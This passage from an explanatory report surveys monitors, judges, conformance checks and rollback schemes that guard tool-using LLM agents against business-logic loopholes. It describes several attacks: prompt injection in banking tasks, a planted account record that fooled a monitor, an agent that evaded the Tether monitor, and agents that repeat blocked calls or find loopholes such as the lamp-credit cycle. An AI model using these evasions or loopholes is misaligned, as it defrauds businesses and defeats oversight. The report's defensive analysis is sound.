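| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard completed very few shop tasks, and in one case study it rejected many calls. AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C on airline tasks. AgentSpec's conformance depends partly on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language, and someone who put more effort into the translation might get better results. Agent-C took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task, 44% longer than the 333 seconds Qwen3-32B took with no guardrail.

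Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace follows the rules and Agent-C approves another call, the longer trace follows them too. The 100% score is therefore guaranteed for the rules Agent-C enforces, as long as the program works as designed.

Those rules may still differ from the business's policy. Let *R* be the set of traces that the written rules allow and *P*, as before, the set that the business permits. Agent-C keeps the agent inside *R*, but a trace in *R* but not in *P* is still a loophole, and it passes this kind of test as fully compliant. If the airline had written only the present-cabin rule, Agent-C would approve all three calls of the round trip.

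The experiments don't test this possibility. In two of the forbidden airline requests, customers ask to change basic economy flights, but neither customer suggests upgrading first.

Regeneration might even lead an agent towards a loophole. After Agent-C rejects a direct change to a basic economy ticket, the model has to propose something else, and an upgrade would pass. A server's refusal can send an agent looking for another route in the same way. A business should therefore check what its agents do right after a monitor blocks them.

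### Testing monitors on recorded traces

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested an existing monitor, MonPoly, on traces that other researchers had recorded. MonPoly's rules can refer to earlier events and to how long ago they happened. The traces came from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection; STAC, which contains chains of harmless-looking calls; and R-Judge, a set of safe and unsafe agent records.

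The first test used five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. But they also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, far too many for a monitor that blocks calls automatically.

The rules did poorly because the traces almost never record an approval. A rule that requires approval before any payment flags nearly every payment, much as a list of risky tools would. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

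A rule that used the history worked better. Suppose an agent reads an email, looks up past transactions and sends money. In an honest run, the recipient's account number appears in the past transactions, but in an attack it appears only in the text of the email. The calls are the same in both runs, so the monitor has to compare the recipient with the results of earlier calls.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags payments to anyone not already in the account's records. It raised false alarms in 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, down from 11 when every unapproved payment was flagged, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

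An attacker could defeat the first version of this rule by planting one line of text that looked like an account record. With that line in place, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged. The researchers changed the rule to accept an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms. The two versions give identical results on ordinary traces, so only a test with an attacker would reveal the weakness.

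### What the recordings leave out

Kekatos and colleagues also measured how often each collection contains the information that history rules need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient of a payment or message | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
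| Structured changes of state | None | None | None |

These collections are therefore a poor way to test most of the rules that matter for business-logic loopholes. Checking the lamp shop's rule requires a record of which orders a customer has cancelled and how much credit they have spent, and checking a 24-hour cancellation rule requires timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues had to invent logs to test rules about time. In one of these logs, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the customer consented and flagged the same action at 48 hours.

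One proposal is to record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the approval and the state before and after. But extra fields won't help if the customer has no chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, for example, the simulated user sends only one message, at the start, so it can't approve later actions.

τ-bench is better in this respect. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer clearly gives permission before the agent changes anything. However, τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't show how many a monitor would catch. A good benchmark for loopholes would combine conversations like these with complete records and labelled violations, including some in which every call passes its per-call check.

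Replaying recordings also can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which would give a live monitor time to intervene. The agent might then stop, ask the user or try another approach.

### Tether

Some agents write commands and programs instead of choosing from a list of tools. Their calls are harder to check because a command such as "run this script" doesn't show which files the script will read or where it will send them.

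*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries out each command from such an agent before letting it take effect. The monitor runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records what it does, and holds back any messages to the network. It then translates the command into a series of simpler actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against its rules. If the rules allow every action, the monitor makes the changes permanent and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

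Tether tracks history by labelling files. Suppose an agent is allowed to upload a public status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report's file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether labels the file as sensitive after the copy, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. The two upload commands are identical, as were the two $50 redemptions in the lamp shop.

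The researchers used Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove several facts about the part of Tether that applies rules. For instance, adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's refusal, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved seven guarantees about the policy they tested, including that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any, however many actions it takes.

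The proofs don't cover the step that turns a command's behaviour into simpler actions. If Tether missed a copy, it would apply the correct rule to an incomplete history. Sistla and colleagues tested this step with randomly generated workflows and an agent that tried to evade the monitor. As they fixed the gaps the agent found, its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions.

On two benchmarks of programming and system administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, but it also blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A model-based judge with the same policy caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Tether's figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers refined its policy using traces from the same benchmarks.

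When attacks are rare, even a 4.7% false alarm rate can mean that most blocks stop harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 runs contain 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless runs. Tether would block all 100 attacks and about 4,700 harmless runs, so only about 2% of its blocks would stop an attack. Some false alarms occur when an agent searches every file on a computer, because Tether must then treat the secret files as read. Recording each command's behaviour also slowed the experiments.

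Tether can't determine whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a person or another system to assess the content. Tether also doesn't yet model background programs or database operations, although it can block them or ask the user about them.

For similar reasons, Tether would probably miss the lamp cycle. On the agent's computer, every order and cancellation is a message to the shop that involves no secret file. The loophole depends on the shop's credit records, which Tether doesn't track. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding counts of actions, which could at least limit how many orders an agent cancels.

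### Around the agent or inside the service

Agent-C and Tether each wrap a single agent. A shop could instead put a monitor inside its own service to check calls from every customer, agent and script.

| Situation | Monitor around the service agent | Monitor inside the service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes a booking before the customer agrees | Can compare the call with the conversation | Receives only the change |
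| A customer requests a second certificate for the same flight in a new chat | Misses it unless it looks up the account's history | Has both requests in the same history |
| A customer's own agent runs the lamp cycle | Never receives the calls | Receives every call |
| Two agents spend the same $50 of credit at once | May approve both | Can handle the account's calls one at a time |

A customer's agent might have its own monitor, but the shop can't rely on it to enforce the shop's credit rules. The customer may have configured that monitor only to protect their own money and files.

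Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records while it works. With many customers and agents, that assumption can fail. For example, Agent-C might find $50 of credit and approve a redemption just before another agent spends the credit. A monitor inside the service can prevent this race only if it checks the rule and changes the records in the same transaction.

A monitor inside the service cannot directly check what a customer agreed to. Kamath and colleagues' system records consent through a special tool, `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls after the customer says yes. A service could require the same record, but the agent could call the tool too early, by mistake or because a customer had misled it. It would be safer for the customer to press a confirmation button that sends the approval, with the exact booking and price, straight to the service.

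Rules about money, stock and credit therefore belong in the service, where a customer can't avoid them by using another agent. A monitor around the service agent is better for rules about the conversation, such as explaining a charge before asking the customer to accept it. Some rules need both, such as a limit of one compensation certificate per incident. The service has to count the certificates, and the monitor has to use the conversation to work out whether two complaints concern the same incident.

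## Judging whole sessions and undoing what got through

A monitor can only apply rules that are precise enough to write as code. Many of a business's expectations are never made that precise, and some abuse will get past the rules that are. A business can instead have a language model judge conversations as they happen, or search its records afterwards and undo any abuse it finds.

### A policy as a graph of steps

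In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn the policies of three τ²-bench businesses (the airline, the shop and a phone company) into *workflow graphs*. Each node is a step, such as looking up an order or asking the customer to confirm, and the edges show which step may come next. To cancel an order in the shop, the agent has to find the order, check that it is still pending, get a reason that the policy accepts, ask for confirmation, cancel, and check that the cancellation worked. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand but didn't edit the graphs.

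A second model, the *verifier*, follows the customer's requests through the graph. Before each of the agent's replies to the customer, it does three things:

1. It reads the conversation and updates a list of open requests, since a customer may want a refund and a new booking at once.
2. It takes each request from its last recorded step and moves it past every step that the conversation now satisfies.
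3. It stops at the first unsatisfied step and tells the agent what to do there.

Ordinary code stores the position of each request, so the verifier doesn't have to track it. The customer's statement is enough for choices and consent, but a claim such as "I have insurance" counts only if a tool result confirms it.

Calls that change the records have their own nodes, and the verifier authorises one only when a request has met every condition for it. If the agent tries such a call too early, the code removes it before it reaches the server and runs the verifier again, but it does this only once per customer message. In a stress test, the researchers forced the agent to repeat a removed call immediately in 13 cases, and all 13 repeats went through. PolicyGuide is therefore closer to a persistent adviser than to the formal monitors of the last section.

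The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed correctly in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same group, checks only the calls that change records.

| Business | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop (114) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Most of the benefit is at the phone company, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% at the other two businesses. The gain in the shop and the airline's gain over PolicyGuard could easily be chance. PolicyGuard did better on airline tasks where the agent had to refuse something, scoring 100% against 91.7%.

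A separate verifier seems to matter. When the researchers put the graph in the agent's own prompt instead, its score on a smaller set of shop tasks fell from 57.5% to 35.0%.

The verifier ran 7 to 12 times per task and added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost. An average shop conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35. Of the 160 test runs at the phone company, 18 failed. In ten of those, the verifier sent the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair, and in the other eight, the agent never made a transfer it had said was needed. Of the 142 successful runs, 52 still skipped or misordered a required step.

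### Can a model judge the purpose of a rule?

PolicyGuide probably wouldn't stop the upgrade route that Claude Opus 4.5 found. The verifier's instructions are to apply the conditions the policy states for each call, "adding none it does not state", and each call in that route meets its stated conditions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can reproduce the mistakes in the policy it is based on.

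The lamp shop could instead tell a verifier that store credit is meant to reward purchases customers keep, and ask whether a session defeats that purpose. A model could then flag a session with five orders, five cancellations and a redemption, even if nobody had written *r* ≤ 10*k*. It might also catch a variation that the formula's author never considered.

The difficulty is that a model may give different verdicts on the same session. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, with identical inputs and the setting that should minimize randomness. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the prompts. Verdicts were more consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each on whether the agent had admitted that its work was incomplete.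 All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs.

The second task is closer to judging a shopping session, so the higher figure may be the better guide. But most of Opus 4.8's disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed to finish or had merely failed to mention a gap. Loopholes also produce many fine distinctions like this, and a judge is needed more for those than for cases where everyone would agree.

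A judge's verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge records of agents' actions against a safety policy, then changed the policy. When they made it more lenient, between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges do follow the policy. But when they moved the exceptions to the front without changing the meaning, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 9.1% more verdicts than it did when rerun on the same text. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model they tested, showed no such effect, although its verdicts still differed in 6.3% of pairs of identical reruns.

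None of these experiments asked a model about the purpose of a refund rule, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. Still, they suggest that a business should test its judge again after editing the policy, even if the edit only makes the wording clearer. It should also save each verdict and reuse it if the same customer asks again. Otherwise, an agent that gets a refusal may get a different answer by starting a new chat.

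A majority vote helps, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 votes on average to match the verdict of 50 votes with 95% probability. If PolicyGuide needed 11 votes at every check, its cost would rise from about $0.40 to about $4.40 per conversation. That could make sense for a $600 compensation claim but not for a $10 credit. A formula is cheaper for anything a business can count, and it gives the same answer every time.

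### Comparing records with the intended process

Checks run afterwards have more time and more data. *Conformance checking*, a branch of process mining, compares what happened with a model of what should have happened. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* that it needs an *event log* and a model of the permitted sequences of activities. Each entry in the log records an activity, its time and the *case* it belongs to, such as one order.

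The leading method looks for the permitted sequence closest to each recorded one. For example, a shop might permit order → pay → pack → ship, while the recorded sequence is order → pack → ship. The closest match needs one correction, adding the missing payment. The worst possible match would delete all three recorded steps and add all four permitted ones, for seven corrections. The recorded sequence's *fitness* is therefore 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

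Fitness doesn't measure how much a deviation matters. If the warehouse packs a lamp before the customer pays, the log contains order → pack → pay → ship. Matching it takes two corrections out of a possible eight, so its fitness is 0.75. This paid order scores worse than the unpaid one. A shop can fix this by penalizing a missing payment much more than early packing. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which adapts conformance checking to agents' tool calls, similarly gives each rule a weight.

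If each order is a case, the lamp cycle gets a perfect score under any weights. The model has to allow order → cancel because customers may cancel, and all five orders follow that sequence exactly. The shop can see the abuse only when it groups the orders together.

### Adding up across sessions and accounts

*What Can Database Query Processing Do for Instance-Spanning Constraints?* (Aamer, Montali and Van den Bussche, 2022) discusses rules that cover several cases, such as "at most three orders per customer". Whether a rule spans cases depends on what the business calls a case. This rule spans several cases if each order is its own case, but only one if all of a customer's orders belong to the same case.

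They write such rules as pairs of database queries. The first lists everyone the rule applies to, and the second finds those who break it. For the lamp shop, the first query could list customers who have spent credit, and the second could pick out those who break *r* ≤ 10*k*. The shop could run both every night without touching the code that handles orders.

The same queries can also group customers' accounts. Suppose the shop ignores up to $10 of unearned credit per account, because people sometimes cancel innocently. An agent opens five accounts, runs one lamp cycle in each, and makes every call in a separate session.

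| What the shop groups together | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Calls in one session | A single order, cancellation or redemption |
| Events for one order | An ordinary cancellation |
| Orders on one account | $10 of unearned credit, within the allowance |
| Accounts with the same payment card | $50 of unearned credit |

A monitor that follows only one session or one account would allow every call here. If the agent uses five cards, the shop can group orders by delivery address instead. But 200 students might share the address of a hall of residence, and a few innocent cancellations among them would look like a scheme. Totals for a wider group can reveal more abuse, but they also combine more people who have nothing to do with each other.

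Many businesses already have suitable data. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) uses the records that companies routinely keep of how requests pass between their programs. But Rehse and colleagues report that few organisations use conformance checking, partly because it takes a lot of computing and needs a process model that may not exist. Predicting violations is less developed still. As of 2022, according to *Predictive Compliance Monitoring in Process-Aware Information Systems*, existing methods forecast them within single cases but not across cases.

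### When nearly every alarm is false

These searches will also flag honest customers, much as Tether blocked harmless runs. For example, a hypothetical shop has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,100 |

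About 2% of flagged sessions (99 / 5,100) are abusive. That is no better than in the Tether example, even though this detector has a much lower false alarm rate, because abuse is ten times rarer here. Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer intrusions.

If the shop blocks every flagged session automatically, it turns away about 50 honest customers for each abuser. Some of those customers will lose a booking they needed, and an honest customer's agent may buy from another shop instead.

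Human review avoids that but can cost more than it saves. At five minutes per alarm, 5,100 alarms take 425 hours. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, the shop spends $12,750 to find 99 bad sessions. If each of those would have cost the shop $50, catching them saves $4,950. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 98% of cases may also start approving sessions without looking.

Catching the last abusive session would hardly change these figures. The shop would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct. A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 89 abusive sessions and 50 honest ones remain flagged, so 64% of the remaining alarms are correct. Running the same model again probably wouldn't help as much, because it would tend to misjudge the same customers.

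The shop can also choose a milder response than blocking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. After a first alarm, the shop might only hold back some credit and let the customer keep shopping, since a mistaken hold is much easier to put right than a lost sale.

### Undoing a series of calls

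A business that finds abuse may want to reverse it. The standard approach comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which describes how to avoid locking a database throughout a long operation. A *saga* splits the operation into short transactions. If one fails, the system runs *compensating transactions* to correct those that have already succeeded.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply this to LLM agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. Their system has logged each successful call and has `cancel_flight` recorded as the call that reverses `book_flight`. It first retries the car booking, then looks for an alternative, and if both fail, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Ordinary code runs the rollback, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to undo.

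On the τ²-bench airline tasks, this raised an agent's success rate from 82% to 97%, counting proper refusals as successes. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. The system cleaned up correctly in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, so compensation isn't yet reliable.

RAC normally begins a rollback when a call fails. Exploiting a loophole doesn't make any call fail, so a detector or a reviewer would have to start the rollback. If the system finds no compensating call, it treats the original call as having nothing to undo, which is right for a call that prints a message but wrong for one that emails a gift card code. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

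Even a successful compensation may not restore the earlier state. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, notes that a bank reversing a mistaken credit may find that the customer has already withdrawn the money. Other people's actions can also prevent a full reversal, as when a hotel has already given a mistakenly cancelled room to another guest.

### A refund is also a call

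In the lamp shop, `cancel_order` is the obvious compensation for `create_order`, but it leaves the $10 credit in place, so a saga that uses this pair contains the shop's original loophole.

A saga may even open a new way to use the loophole. Suppose the shop begins selling a set of a $100 lamp and a $60 chair, and adds a saga so that nobody ends up with half a set. An agent orders the set while the chair is out of stock.

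| Call | Who makes it | Result | Net charge to card | Store credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_order`, lamp | Customer's agent | Pass | $100 | $10 |
| `create_order`, chair | Customer's agent | Refused, out of stock | $100 | $10 |
| `cancel_order`, lamp | Shop's recovery code | Pass | $0 | $10 |

The agent can repeat this until the chair is back in stock. The shop's own recovery code completes each cycle and the agent never cancels anything, so a limit on how often customers may cancel wouldn't stop it.

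Compensating calls therefore need the same rules as any others. The earlier credit rule would catch this version too, because it compares credit with orders regardless of who cancelled them. A better compensation would reverse every effect in the log, including the credit. The shop also has to count automatic refunds together with those from its service agent, or a customer could collect both for the same lamp. Apology payments for false alarms need a limit as well, since an agent could learn to set off alarms on purpose.

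### Paying later, and asking first

Withholding money is easier than recovering it. With *delayed settlement*, the shop accepts a call immediately but waits before making its result final. A reward might appear as "pending" for three days while the nightly queries run and someone reviews any alarms. The delay has to be longer than the checks take, or the customer can spend the reward before the shop finds the problem.

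The shop can delay every reward or only the flagged ones. In the invented example, delaying every reward would make 999,900 honest sessions wait. Delaying only the flagged ones would affect about 5,000 honest sessions and miss one abusive session. If each reward is worth $50, the shop would then be holding about $250,000 that belongs to honest customers to protect $4,950. Few people would mind waiting three days for store credit they hadn't planned to use, but a customer who needs a $500 refund to pay for another flight might mind a great deal.

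Some steps can't be undone. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction*, a guide for software designers, recommends placing such steps after all the critical checks. Once a saga passes the step Microsoft calls the *pivot*, it can only go forward. In the lamp shop, emailing a gift card code would be a pivot, so the shop should check where the credit came from before it sends the code.

A business can also require a person to approve such steps. ASD recommended human review after the gym agent removed a stranger from a waitlist and couldn't put them back. Bird could have refused that call, but a user's approval won't always protect other people, because the user may benefit from the harm. The gym would need its own approval step for calls that affect another member, or better, a check that blocks them.

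Approval works only if the person approving has enough information. Someone shown "redeem $50 of credit, balance $50" has the same information as the per-call check and will probably approve it, so the request should also show that the credit came from five cancelled orders. Each approval makes a customer wait for staff, perhaps overnight, so a shop should require it only for steps that are both expensive and irreversible. The shop can let a customer buy a $10 light bulb with store credit, then deduct the $10 from the next reward if it finds that the customer never earned the credit.
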